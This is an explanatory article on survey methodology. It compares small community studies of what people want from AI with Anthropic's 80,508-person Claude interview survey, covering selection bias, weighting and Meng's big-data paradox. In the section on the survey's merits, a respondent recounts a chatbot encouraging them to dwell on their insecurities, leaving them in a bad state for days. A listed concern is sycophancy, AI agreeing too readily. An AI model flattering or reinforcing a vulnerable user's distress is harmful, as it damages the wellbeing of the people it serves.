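# Comparing small community samples with large surveys on what people want from AI

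## What is being compared when a small community study is set beside a large survey?

Companies that build AI systems and researchers who study them ask people what they want from AI, partly to decide how the systems should behave. Some ask as many people as they can reach. In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by the model, and 80,508 people took part. Others talk to a few dozen people whom a large survey would probably miss or average in with everyone else, such as blind users, speakers of a language that AI systems handle badly, or people who treat a chatbot as a companion. The calculations below use 51 people as the size of such a community study, an illustrative number not taken from any particular study.

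On 18 March 2026, the day Anthropic published its survey results, *Anthropic Just Surveyed ~81,000 People About AI* (FLARE Collective, 2026) compared them with the results of FLARE's own survey of 60 people. FLARE is a group that studies and advocates for people with AI companions.

Either kind of study may end up shaping a model. Anthropic writes in *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) that the interviews inform how it builds Claude. Small groups have had influence for longer, commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a language model towards the kind of answer they pick. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that only 29 gave the number of people who did the rating, which was usually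 below 100. A sample of 51 is therefore ordinary in this field, though it is much less common to choose participants for who they are.

### How people come to be in a sample

A town library might want to know whether its opening hours suit the town. The *target population* is the people the conclusion is about, which here means everyone who lives in the town, including those who never visit the library. The *sampling frame* is the list or channel through which the library can reach and invite people. If the library uses its list of card holders, it excludes residents without a card before the survey begins.

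In a *probability sample*, everyone in the sampling frame has a known, non-zero chance of selection. A library might, for example, draw 200 card numbers by lot and write to those people. In a *purposive sample*, the librarians choose people because of who they are or what they have experienced, such as a night-shift nurse, a father of three small children and a woman who uses a wheelchair. In a *self-selected sample*, people answer an open invitation, such as a stack of forms left by the library door for anyone to fill in.

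If the library drew its 200 card numbers a second time, it would get different people and a slightly different result. This chance variation is *random error*, and it shrinks as the sample grows. *Selection bias* is error that arises because the people who answer differ from those who don't on the matter asked about. People who fill in a form at the door on a Tuesday morning are able to get to the library at that time, so they will tend to like its hours.

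Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the future of polling describes a probability sample. Pew, an American polling organisation, selects addresses at random from a list of all US home addresses and writes to them by post, and nobody can volunteer. Statisticians can calculate a margin of sampling error for such a sample, which is the range within which chance variation will usually keep the result. For 51 people and an evenly split question, the margin is about 14 percentage points either way. *Sampling Methods for Political Polling* (2022), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), warns that such a margin may mislead when people's chances of selection are unknown.

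Anthropic's survey falls under that warning. AAPOR's own example of a self-selected sample is an invitation offered to every visitor to a website, which is close to what Anthropic did. Anthropic invited every account holder, but the chance that a given person would accept is unknown, and those who accepted may well differ from the rest. Anthropic's follow-up analysis, *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), states that its data cover only holders of personal accounts "who chose to respond". Neither the 51 people nor the 80,508 are therefore a random sample, since researchers typically pick the participants in a community study and the large survey's respondents picked themselves.

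How much it matters that a survey misses some people depends on which population the conclusion is about. The Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026), a separate survey, covered 51,993 Americans from the online panel of the polling firm YouGov, including people who do not use AI. Of those who never use it, 70% worried about AI taking jobs, compared with 54% of those who use it at work every day. A survey of Claude users will probably understate this worry among the public, because it reaches many people who use AI daily at work and almost nobody who never uses it. If the conclusion is only about Claude users, leaving out non-users does not bias it, though missing the users who ignored the invitation still might.

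Random selection doesn't guarantee a representative sample either. In *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys*, a brief for a US government agency, Bailey and Brick (2024) point out that pollsters contact people at random, but those who respond are far from a random subset. Some prominent political polls get answers from only 1% or 2% of the people they contact. In one high-quality Pew poll, the share of young people was 10 percentage points too low and the share with postgraduate degrees was 12 points too high. Brick nonetheless judges that polls that contact people at random have mostly stayed close to the truth. Pew grants that self-selected polls can match random ones on broad questions such as approval of the president. But self-selected polls have gone wrong on young adults and on rare behaviours and beliefs, so a large open survey may not measure small groups well.

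### Five kinds of claim

Whether FLARE's 51 respondents can be compared with Anthropic's 80,508 depends on what someone wants to conclude. For example, both have figures on how people view the limits that developers place on what a model will say. Of FLARE's respondents, 95% wanted less censorship and fewer guardrails. Of Anthropic's, 11.7% voiced a concern that AI is too restricted. People might use these numbers to support any of five different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

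1. How common a view is, or a prevalence claim: "about 12% of Claude users think AI is too restricted." This needs a sample that resembles the target population on the matter asked about, and enough people to keep random error small.
2. Whether two groups differ: "people with AI companions object to restrictions more than other users do." This needs the same question and the same way of sorting answers in both groups, and a gap too large for random error or selection bias to explain.
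3. Whether a view, need or harm exists at all, or an existence claim: "a sudden refusal has distressed someone who was confiding in a chatbot." This needs one credible, well-documented case.
4. Why people hold a view and what they mean by it: "by 'censorship' these users mean that the model changes its manner halfway through a conversation." This needs people's reasons in their own words, with room for follow-up questions.
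5. What ought to be done: "developers should loosen the restrictions." This needs facts of the kinds above, and also an argument about whose interests count and how heavily.

The large gap between 95% and 11.7% may not reflect a difference between the groups, because Anthropic's figure comes from an open question. The company cautions that its measures rest on what respondents happened to mention, so 11.7% is the share who brought the subject up. The share who would have agreed if an interviewer had asked them directly could be a good deal higher.

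FLARE's article moves between several of these claims. It is sounder when it argues that a need exists. For instance, it notes that the worry about AI that flatters its users appears in both surveys, and concludes that the need behind it is real. But it ends by wrongly asserting that the need for platforms to support relational uses of AI "has 80,508 data points behind it". Anthropic asked those people about their own hopes and fears, and FLARE estimates that about 550 of them named romantic connection with AI as part of what they wanted. Those answers are ample evidence that the wish exists, but neither they nor the other interviews settle what platforms should do about it.

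Interview researchers have long generalised from small samples. Lucas (2014), in *Beyond the existence proof*, argued that the usual way of choosing people for in-depth interviews rules this out, and that researchers acknowledge the problem and then generalise anyway. *Using Qualitative Methods to Understand the Interconnections Between Cities and Health*, a 2024 review, holds instead that a few "information-rich cases" can support general statements, often by way of theory. Part of the disagreement is over what "generalising" means. Someone who interviews a dozen people and works out how a refusal comes to feel like a rejection may have found a process that operates in many others. That counts as generalising in the review's sense, but it doesn't justify an estimate of what percentage of users feel rejected.

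A study can compare responses within its sample without claiming to estimate opinion in the wider population. For *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), researchers recruited 200 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant judged 12 scenarios, which gave 2,400 ratings and a reasonable basis for comparing the scenarios. The researchers explicitly state that they do not use the sample to estimate opinion in the population, and they treat themes raised by only a few participants as exploratory.

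### Preferences, concerns and values

Studies of what people want from AI also differ in whether they collect preferences, concerns, or values. A preference is what someone picks, such as the shorter of two answers. A concern is something a person fears or objects to, such as becoming worse at her job because she relies on a chatbot. A value is what a person thinks matters and why, for example that people should be able to do their own work unaided. The three are connected, but knowing one isn't enough to infer another. Someone might pick the shorter answer because she values independence, or because she is in a hurry.

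In Anthropic's interviews, many respondents first asked for more productivity and mentioned something else only when the interviewer asked what that would make possible. A wish to automate email, for example, became a wish for time with family. A researcher who had stopped at the first answer would have recorded a preference and perhaps reported it as a value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons. Preferences therefore carry information about values and can serve as a proxy for them, but developers should not treat them as the goal.

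Even when people explicitly name a value, they may mean different things by it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 short written answers from people in 75 countries about how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was by far the most common request, at 49%. Some of those people meant that the model should cite sources, others that it should report expert opinion, and some wanted it to voice unpopular views. A developer can't tell from the 49% figure alone which of these behaviours to build. Asking people to choose between two answers helps even less, since, as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note, a choice doesn't reveal why the person made it, how strong the preference was, or whether they were choosing for themselves or for the public good.

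Researchers often treat preferences and values as the same thing. Smart and colleagues found that 79% of their 94 papers neither defined nor described values, and that 82% used preferences as a stand-in. Both figures are somewhat uncertain, because two readers of the same paper agreed only about 75% of the time on whether it defined values, and about 86% of the time on whether it treated values as preferences or as principles. The team also gathered its papers by following citations to four well-known works on training models with human feedback, a field where preferences are likely to dominate. The 82% is still good evidence that substituting preferences for values is common in that influential strand of research, but it may not hold for everyone who writes about AI and values.

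### What AI safety and ethics researchers make of studies with people

The influence of a study of 51 people depends partly on whether the researchers who receive it regard it as evidence. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Of those surveyed, 32 worked mainly on technical questions, 26 on sociotechnical ones (how people and AI systems affect each other), 25 on governance and 10 on ethics and philosophy.

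Respondents in every discipline wanted to do more research with human participants than they were doing. Bo and colleagues also asked about representative samples and studies targeted at a particular community. They found no significant preference for either, though with 93 respondents they could have missed a modest one. The disciplines differed in how useful they thought research with human participants was. When the survey described a serious harm that is already occurring, sociotechnical researchers rated methods involving people about 0.7 points higher than methods without them on a five-point scale. Technical researchers also favoured methods involving people, but by about 0.3 points less. Everyone's preference was smaller for less serious or more distant harms.

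The interviews suggest some reasons for the resistance. One sociotechnical researcher complained of an obsession with scale and insisted that "you can still learn a lot from 10 people" if the questions are right and the work is careful. A technical researcher thought qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers. Cost is another reason. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than a thousand dollars, while another had to abandon a study with human participants that would have cost about $300,000. Bo and colleagues also worry that if such research became fashionable, researchers could include participants superficially to make a study look valid, and they coin the term "human-washing" for this.

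They recruited their sample mainly through one conference, that of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI, and through their own networks. More than nine in ten respondents worked in North America or Europe, few came from industry, and those who agreed to an interview were probably already well disposed to human research. The interviews show that some working researchers hold these attitudes and give some of their reasons, but a sample of 93 people who chose to answer is not enough to establish how widely the field shares them.

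## Whom did the 81,000-person survey ask?

Anthropic's 80,508 respondents also chose to answer, and many other people were not invited. Anthropic writes that it invited everyone with a Claude.ai account, but its instructions for taking part describe a somewhat narrower group.

### How the interviews worked

The study opened on 4 December 2025 and ran for a week. People who used Claude.ai that week might see a pop-up inviting them to take part. Anthropic limited the invitation to people with Free, Pro or Max accounts who had signed up at least two weeks earlier (Anthropic, 2025, *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer*). According to an Anthropic privacy notice, the interviewer did not run on Claude for Work, which organisations buy for their staff, or on the API, which developers use to build Claude into other products.

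People who accepted the invitation typed or dictated their answers to Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude instructed to conduct 10-to-15-minute interviews. It asked a set list of questions and added follow-ups based on the answers. A software developer who took part later published the transcript as *anthropic research subject #80,508*. The interviewer first asked what the developer had last used a chatbot for, and then what they would choose if they could wave a magic wand and have AI help with anything in their life. Later it asked about a time when AI had felt like a step towards that wish, and about ways of developing AI that would go against it.

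Claude then sorted the answers into categories, and a small team at Anthropic analysed the results. The respondents came from 159 countries and used 70 languages.

### Hopes and concerns

Anthropic assigned each person's main hope to one of nine categories. About 1% of respondents named no hope.

| What people most wanted from AI | Share |
|---|---|
| Professional excellence (handing over routine tasks to do more demanding work) | 18.8% |
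| Personal transformation (growth, health, emotional support) | 13.7% |
| Life management (schedules, planning, mental load) | 13.5% |
| Time freedom (for family, hobbies, rest) | 11.1% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% |
| Societal transformation (curing disease, reducing poverty) | 9.4% |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% |
| Creative expression | 5.6% |

A person could voice several concerns, and the average was 2.3. About 11% voiced none.

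| What people worried about | Share |
|---|---|
| Unreliability (false answers, invented citations) | 26.7% |
| Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
| Autonomy and agency (AI deciding for people) | 21.9% |
| Cognitive atrophy (losing skills through reliance on AI) | 16.3% |
| Governance (missing laws, unclear liability) | 14.7% |
| Misinformation | 13.6% |
| Surveillance and privacy | 13.1% |
| Malicious use | 13.0% |
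| Meaning and creativity | 11.7% |
| Overrestriction | 11.7% |
| Wellbeing and dependency | 11.2% |
| Sycophancy (AI that agrees too readily) | 10.8% |
| Existential risk | 6.7% |

The first table counts only each person's main hope, so it understates how many people care about each subject. For example, learning was the main hope of 8.4%, but 33% mentioned it as a benefit of AI somewhere in the interview.

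When the interviewer asked respondents whether AI had ever taken a step towards their vision, 81% said yes, and Anthropic rated 67% as positive about AI overall. Anthropic first reported the second figure as "67% of people", then published a correction the next day replacing "people" with "interviewees". The interviewees differ greatly from people in general, because at each stage between the world's population and the final 80,508, some kinds of people were more likely to drop out than others.

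### From everyone to 80,508

People without internet access could not take part. They tend to be poorer, older and more rural than people who are online. It is hard to guess how their answers would have changed the results. Respondents in low- and middle-income countries often hoped that AI would give children a good education whatever their parents earn. People without internet access might want this even more, or they might think AI is irrelevant to them.

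The survey also missed people who don't use AI. In most countries, most people have never used generative AI, according to *What do you want from AI?*, a commentary on the study in the newsletter Hybrid Horizons. Including them would probably have raised the figure for jobs and the economy, judging by the Public Record. It would probably also have lowered the 81% who said that AI had brought them closer to what they wanted, since people who have never used AI have had little chance to benefit from it directly.

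Only people with a Claude account could take part, and many AI users don't have one. This excluded people who used only an AI companion on another company's app. Anthropic notes in its analysis of the economic answers that people use Claude disproportionately for coding, so the survey probably reached more software developers than a survey of all AI users would have. This matters for the productivity results, because faster work was the most common thing respondents said AI had already done for them, at 32%, and most of those descriptions came from developers who were getting more done alone.

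People who use Claude only through an employer's account could not take part either, even if they use it every day. Anthropic cautions that the people it reached may be more likely than others to see the benefits of AI as going to themselves. The interviews give some support for this, since 47% of entrepreneurs, small business owners and people with side projects reported real economic gains from AI, compared with 14% of employees of institutions. If the survey reached too few ordinary employees, it probably overstates how much AI helps workers in general financially. It may also understate the complaint that employers force people to use AI, which Anthropic counted under autonomy and agency.

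Account holders also had to open Claude during the week of the survey. Someone who had tried it, found it useless and stopped would almost certainly have missed the pop-up. Of those who took part, 18.9% said AI had fallen short of their hopes or could not yet do what they had in mind. That share would probably have been higher if people who had given up on Claude had answered too.

Other people saw the pop-up and closed it. Anthropic told people beforehand that it might publish their answers with identifying details removed, and it can store the interviews for up to five years. Anyone who worries about surveillance has a reason to refuse, so the 13.1% figure for surveillance and privacy may be too low even for Claude users. People who distrust AI companies also have a reason to refuse, and there are many of them. In Anthropic's Public Record, only 15% of Americans said they trust these companies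 to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. The developer who published the transcript had read about the interviewer a few days earlier and accepted out of interest. If many others accepted for the same reason, the sample has too many enthusiasts.

Finally, Anthropic used Claude to filter 112,846 responses down to 80,508, according to the news aggregator Particle.news, in *Anthropic's 81,000-User Survey Finds AI Users Chase Productivity, Worry About Reliability*. That removed almost three in ten. Some of those respondents may have been joking, but others may have been in a hurry or unsure what to say. For at least part of its analysis, Anthropic also left out people who had not answered the question about concerns. According to the Hybrid Horizons commentary, 97.6% of respondents gave a substantive answer about their hopes and 88.1% about their concerns. Fatigue may explain some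 of that drop, since the question about concerns came later and Anthropic acknowledges that people may have put in less effort by then.

Anthropic's main report does not give a response rate or the number of people who saw or closed the pop-up. The 80,508 respondents would be about 8% of the people who saw it if there were a million, and less than 1% if there were ten million. The report also doesn't compare respondents with Claude users in general. Anthropic could presumably check whether people who accepted used Claude more often than people who declined, or were more likely to pay for it. This would give some idea of how unusual the respondents were, though not of what the others think about AI.

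### 159 countries

About 23,000 respondents were in North America and 15,000 in Western Europe, together nearly half of the sample. East Asia had about 10,000, Southern and Eastern Europe 9,000, Latin America and the Caribbean 8,000, South Asia 5,000 and Southeast Asia 3,000. Oceania, the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa had about 2,000 each, North Africa had about 1,000, and Central Asia had fewer than 500. The United Kingdom alone had 3,219 (Sim, *81,000 People Share their Views on AI*), more than all of Sub-Saharan Africa.

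A country counts towards the survey's 159 even if only one person there responded. The number of countries therefore shows how widely the survey reached, but a worldwide percentage depends mostly on the regions with the most respondents. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 15% of the world's population but supplied 2.5% of the sample, or about 2,000 people. That is an average of about 40 for each of the region's nearly 50 countries, fewer than the 51 people in a community study.

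Researchers can partly correct such an imbalance by giving more weight to answers from regions with few respondents. In this case, reweighting might not change much. Anthropic classed 33% of all respondents as negative about AI, with regional figures ranging from 24% in Sub-Saharan Africa to 36% in Western Europe. If all twelve regions counted equally, the overall figure would be about 31%.

Weighting does not help if the respondents from a region are unlike their neighbours. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 18% of respondents had no concerns about AI, compared with 8% in North America. Anthropic suggests that people in poorer countries may see new technology as a way to become better off, and that AI may not yet have visibly entered their work. But it also cautions that its users are probably disproportionately early adopters, who are unusually enthusiastic about new technology. This bias may well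 be stronger where fewer people use AI. A Claude user in Kampala is probably less typical of the city's residents than a Claude user in Toronto. If so, some of the difference between the regions comes from differences in who uses Claude, and the survey can't separate this from a real difference in opinion between Ugandans and Canadians.

### Groups that the survey cannot pick out

In the published transcript, the interviewer never asks about age, gender, ethnicity, disability, religion or income. Anthropic had to infer people's occupations from what they happened to mention, and could infer career stage for only about half of them. Within that half, people early in their careers were much more likely than senior workers to worry about losing their jobs to AI, but the pattern may not hold for the rest.

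Disability is even harder to study. At the start of the interview, Claude asked the developer not to share anything private, such as health details. This protects privacy but discourages people from mentioning a disability. Some mentioned one anyway. An office worker in Ukraine who is mute described using Claude to build a text-to-speech program for talking with friends almost in real time. A tradesperson in the United States with a learning disorder was finally able to write code. These accounts show that AI has met these needs for some people, but nobody can calculate what share of disabled respondents had similar experiences, because nobody knows how many there were. The ones who mentioned a disability probably did so because it was relevant to their answer, so a percentage based on them alone would exaggerate how often disabled people turn to AI for help with accessibility.

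People with AI companions present the same problem, since the interviewer didn't ask whether respondents had one. Anthropic can count the respondents who said they wanted a romantic connection with AI, but not those who already had one and talked about their work instead.

Anthropic has recorded such information in other studies. Before the large survey, it tested the interviewer on 1,250 workers it found through crowdworker platforms (websites where people do small paid tasks). It sought out 125 scientists and 125 people in creative professions, and asked all participants about their occupational background in a questionnaire. It could therefore report that 91% of the scientists wanted more help from AI in their research, and it had a clear idea of who the other 9% were. But most of the participants were Western, and Anthropic warned that crowdworkers may be more positive about AI, or more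 experienced with it, than the general workforce.

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a later study of about 2,000 Claude users, included their ages. Of those aged 55 and over, 89% were positive about AI, compared with 75% of those aged 18 to 24, according to an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026) ("Are you living better now that you have AI?"). The large survey may well contain a similar gap, but without people's ages, Anthropic can't check for one or tell whether an excess of older or younger respondents moved the survey's overall figure of 67%.

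### The case for the survey

None of this is a serious objection if the question is about people who regularly use Claude. They are important to ask because they deal with its faults and will notice what Anthropic changes. Many also speak from experience, since 79% of those who named unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions had encountered it themselves. A poll of the general public would include many people who had only heard that chatbots make things up.

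The large sample also helps with studying uncommon experiences. When people described what AI had already done for them, 6.1% mainly described emotional support. That is about 4,900 people, enough to compare their circumstances in some detail, whereas a random sample of 51 respondents would include about three. The sample's size also allows comparisons between occupations. Educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average respondent to have seen AI weaken someone's thinking, presumably their students'. Such a ratio may be accurate even if the percentages behind it are wrong, as long as the survey missed the same kinds of people among educators as among everyone else.

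The best argument for the study is that people could explain themselves. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* says that interviews reveal why people hesitate before ticking a box, while polls record only which box they tick. One woman told the interviewer that she talked to Claude about her grief for her mother because "I have neither friends nor family to confide in". A poll might have counted her as a satisfied user of emotional support and missed her isolation. The developer who published the transcript spent most of the interview on coding and staying in control of the work. They described a period of illness and stress only after Claude asked whether there was anything else. During that period, a chatbot had encouraged them to keep dwelling on their insecurities, which left them in a bad state for days.

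It's less clear that this required an AI interviewer. A reader who commented on the Hybrid Horizons piece had run large studies inside other products with simple open questions and no chatbot, and had also received intensely personal answers. The reader thought people open up because they care about the product and expect their feedback to shape it, and that Anthropic was giving its method too much credit. One comment is weak evidence, but Anthropic's main report doesn't compare the interviews with a written form, which would help test the claim. A form could have partly replaced the follow-up questions by asking everyone what their wish would make possible, though it could not have adapted the question to each answer.

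## Does a very large sample cancel out a biased one?

For 80,508 answers to an evenly split question, the 95% margin of sampling error is about 0.35 percentage points, compared with about 14 for 51 people. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people. But the margin measures only random error. If people who like AI are more likely to accept an interview about it, inviting ten times as many people produces ten times as many answers with the same slant.

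In 1936, the American magazine *Literary Digest* polled 10 million people about the presidential election. According to the website History Matters, it predicted from over 2 million returned cards that the Republican, Alfred Landon, would win 57% of the vote. He got about 37%, and Franklin Roosevelt won. Lohr and Brick (2017), in *Roosevelt Predicted to Win*, note that the magazine took names from telephone directories and car registration lists, and that only 24% of the people it polled replied.

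### Where the error comes from

*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) derives a formula for the error in a survey's average that applies whether or not the researchers chose people at random. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, and half of them want the library to open on Sundays. A hundred people fill in a form, and 60 of them want Sunday opening. The survey's result is 60%, which is 10 points too high.

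1. Give every adult in the town two numbers. G is 1 for people who want Sunday opening and 0 for everyone else. R is 1 for people who filled in the form and 0 for everyone else. R × G is therefore 1 only for people who did both.
2. The form's result is the town-wide average of R × G divided by the town-wide average of R, or 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.60. The average of R is the share of the population that answered, written f.
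3. Subtracting the true share, which is the average of G, gives the error: (average of R × G − average of R × average of G) / f. In the town this is (0.06 − 0.05) / 0.10 = 0.10.
4. The part in brackets is the covariance of R and G, which equals their correlation multiplied by their two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)).
5. Dividing by f leaves Meng's identity:

**error = correlation of R and G × √((1 − f) / f) × standard deviation of G**

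The correlation is zero if people who hold the view and people who don't are equally likely to answer. The square root gets smaller as the survey covers more of the population. The standard deviation of G is 0.5 when opinion splits evenly and smaller when most people agree with each other. In the town, the three numbers are 0.067, 3 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.10. The identity follows from algebra alone, provided people report their views accurately. Random selection typically keeps the size of the correlation to about 1 divided by the square root of the population size.

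The effective sample size follows from this. In a simple random sample, the average squared error is roughly the squared standard deviation divided by the number of people. Setting that equal to the square of Meng's error and solving for the number of people gives:

**effective sample size ≈ f / (1 − f) ÷ correlation²**

For the town this is 25, so the hundred forms are about as accurate as 25 adults drawn by lot.

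### An illustration with 80,508 answers

Suppose an AI model has 20 million users, half of them hold some view, and 80,508 of them answer a survey. The share who answer, f, is about 0.4%, and the square root of (1 − f)/f is 15.7. If the correlation between answering and holding the view is 0.01, the error is 0.01 × 15.7 × 0.5, or about 8 points. The survey would report 58% instead of 50%, with a margin of error of 0.35 points. Its effective sample size would be about 40. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the correlation for Anthropic's study.

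When so few people answer, the correlation can't be large, so even 0.01 is not negligible. In this example, it would reach only 0.064 even if every respondent held the view. At 0.01, 4.7 out of every 1,000 people who hold the view answer, compared with 3.4 out of every 1,000 who don't. A gap of that size between AI enthusiasts and other people is plausible.

| Correlation | How much likelier people with the view are to answer | Error in points | Effective sample size |
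|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3% | 0.8 | about 4,000 |
| 0.003 | 10% | 2.4 | about 450 |
| 0.005 | 17% | 3.9 | about 160 |
| 0.01 | 37% | 7.9 | about 40 |
| 0.02 | 92% | 15.7 | about 10 |

The second column is probably the easiest to understand, and it also shows why the guess of 20 million matters little. If people with the view are 37% more likely to answer, the result will be about 58% whether the model has 2 million users or 200 million, and whether 8,000 people answer or 800,000. A larger sample reduces this bias only when it includes most of the population, because few people are then left out who could differ. Meng finds that records covering 80% of a population can be more trustworthy than a random survey of 1% with a 60% response rate. The 80,508 people in this example are a far smaller share of the population than 80%.

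Elections let researchers calculate the correlation afterwards. Meng put it at about −0.005 for Donald Trump's voters in a large 2016 survey, meaning they were slightly less likely to take part. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the calculation with 60,000 respondents from 2024 and got between −0.003 and −0.0044, depending on whether non-voters were included. The 2024 survey had 4,222 respondents in Texas and 88 in Wyoming, but for estimating Trump's share of the vote, their effective sample sizes were 19 and 17. Those figures include people who didn't vote, so they probably exaggerate the loss, but the extra 4,000 Texans still added almost nothing to the estimate's accuracy.

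### The 51 people have a bias of their own

The effective size of 40 does not show that a community study of 51 people is better, because 51 is the study's actual size, and its effective size depends on how people came to take part. If people with the view were 37% more likely to end up in the small study too, its result would also be about 8 points too high on average, with a lot of random error as well. Its effective size would then be about 23.

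Researchers who choose participants for their experiences usually bias the sample much more, and do so deliberately. If people with the view were five times as likely as others to be among the 51, the study would on average report 83% when the true share was 50%, and its effective size would be about two. This isn't a flaw in a study that doesn't try to estimate how common the view is.

Small samples do have one advantage: their wide margins make them less misleading. With a bias of 8 points, the 14-point margin around the small study's result would still include the true figure about 80% of the time, while the large survey's margin would almost never include it. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." But an estimate of 58%, give or take 14 points, is not much use for judging how common a view is either.

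### The vaccine surveys

Researchers can rarely check a survey's error, because nobody knows what the whole population thinks. COVID-19 vaccination was an exception, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) kept a count. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared that count with three online surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a first dose.

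| Survey | Typical size | How it reached people | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Invitations in Facebook users' news feeds | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Texts and emails to a random sample of households with known contact details | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | A panel recruited by post from random addresses, with tablets for people without internet access | 4.2 points |

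Axios-Ipsos, the smallest survey, was by far the most accurate. Its 95% margins included the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves, while the Facebook survey's margins were too narrow to see on a graph and far from that figure. In April 2021, the Facebook survey had an effective sample size of less than 10. But Axios-Ipsos wasn't accurate because it was small, since two of the three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined also missed the CDC's figure.

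Some of the error may have come from the answers rather than from who gave them. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who helped run the Facebook survey, point out in *Big data, big problems* that it asked people directly whether they had been vaccinated. Axios-Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had been, with "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one possible answer. Unvaccinated people may have found it easier to be honest when they could say yes on behalf of a relative. Reinhart and Tibshirani present this only as a possibility, but they are right that the calculated correlation reflects both selection bias and false or mistaken answers. This makes it less useful for diagnosing what went wrong, though the surveys' estimates were just as far off either way.

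A similar comparison in India gave even larger errors. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) found that the Indian version of the Facebook survey, with about 25,000 responses a week, overestimated vaccination by 37 percentage points on average. Its effective sample size was about 2. A telephone survey of about 2,700 people a week, selected at random, was still 14 points too high, probably because the people who didn't respond differed from those who did.

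### What weighting can repair

Researchers can use *weighting* to correct for differences in occupation as well as region. Suppose that half of a survey's respondents are software developers, although developers make up only a fifth of users. If 10% of the developers and 30% of the other respondents worry about losing their jobs to AI, the unweighted share who worry is 20%. Giving each developer's answer less weight, so that developers count for a fifth of the total, raises that share to 26%.

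The weighted estimate is right only if the non-developers who answered resemble those who didn't. If people who feel threatened by AI were less willing to talk to one, the share of all non-developers who are worried might be 40%, which would make the true figure 34%. Weighting has corrected the shortage of non-developers but not the shortage of worried ones, and nobody can weight by worry without already knowing how many users are worried.

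The Household Pulse survey had this problem. Its sample included far too many graduates, and although its designers weighted the answers to correct for education, race, age and sex, it still overestimated vaccination by more than 10 percentage points in late May. Weighting also increases random error, because it may give a few people's answers a lot of influence. It made this survey's margins of error as wide as those of a random sample of about 16,000 people, even though the actual sample was 75,000.

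Bradley and colleagues also reweighted the Axios-Ipsos data with the Facebook survey's cruder weights, which used only age and gender. The resulting estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 points for the Facebook survey. Most of the advantage of Axios-Ipsos therefore came from how it recruited people. Pew Research Center (2023) found much the same when it applied one weighting scheme to six samples of about 5,000 Americans. According to a Pew Research Center presentation, the scheme covered 12 variables, including religion, party and internet use. On 27 questions with known answers, the three self-selected samples still had larger errors on average than the three recruited from random addresses.

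The closest evidence on attitudes to AI comes from the Sentience Institute, a research group that surveys Americans about the moral status of AI. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) put the same questions to 1,510 American adults from Prolific and 1,099 recruited by the polling company Ipsos and similar panels. They used Prolific's paid "Representative Sample" option, and the two samples were close on age and sex. But 64% of the Prolific sample had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the Ipsos sample. The Prolific sample was also more liberal and less religious.

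Pauketat and colleagues weighted the Prolific and Ipsos samples to match the census and still found differences too large to put down to chance on 82% of the questions. For example, 57% of the Prolific sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% of the Ipsos sample. The Prolific sample also saw AI as less of a threat. Measured traits such as age, income, politics and experience with AI explained about 4% of the gap in moral concern for AI, and they predicted a gap in perceived threat in the opposite direction to the one found. Pauketat and colleagues conclude that it would be hard to adjust Prolific's results to match those from Ipsos.

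The Ipsos figures may also be wrong. One of the researchers writes in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* that Ipsos also fills quotas from online panels, and that different online samples may have further unknown biases. Still, the comparison shows that two samples can match on age and sex and differ by 9 points on AI. Anthropic's respondents have more experience with AI than either sample, so even if Anthropic had recorded their age and sex, weighting by these would probably not have made them representative of the public.

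Weighting works much better when researchers have an outside figure closely related to what they want to measure. Lohr and Brick calculated that the *Literary Digest* would have predicted Roosevelt's victory if it had weighted its cards by how people said they had voted in the previous election. When Chooi corrected the 2024 survey using the bias measured in 2016, the typical error in Trump's share of a state's vote fell from 13 points to 5. There is no such count of what people want from AI. Anthropic could probably weight responses by how often people use Claude and whether they pay for it. This would help if heavy users hold different views, but it would do little about people who closed the pop-up because they distrust AI companies.

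### What a large biased sample is still good for

Reinhart and Tibshirani argue that the Facebook survey was designed to detect changes and compare places, and that its critics judged it on a different task. A constant bias does little harm to these comparisons. If a survey overstates vaccination by 10 points in both April and May, its estimate of the change is still correct. They calculated that by the summer of 2021, a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to rank the US states by vaccination as accurately as the Facebook survey did.

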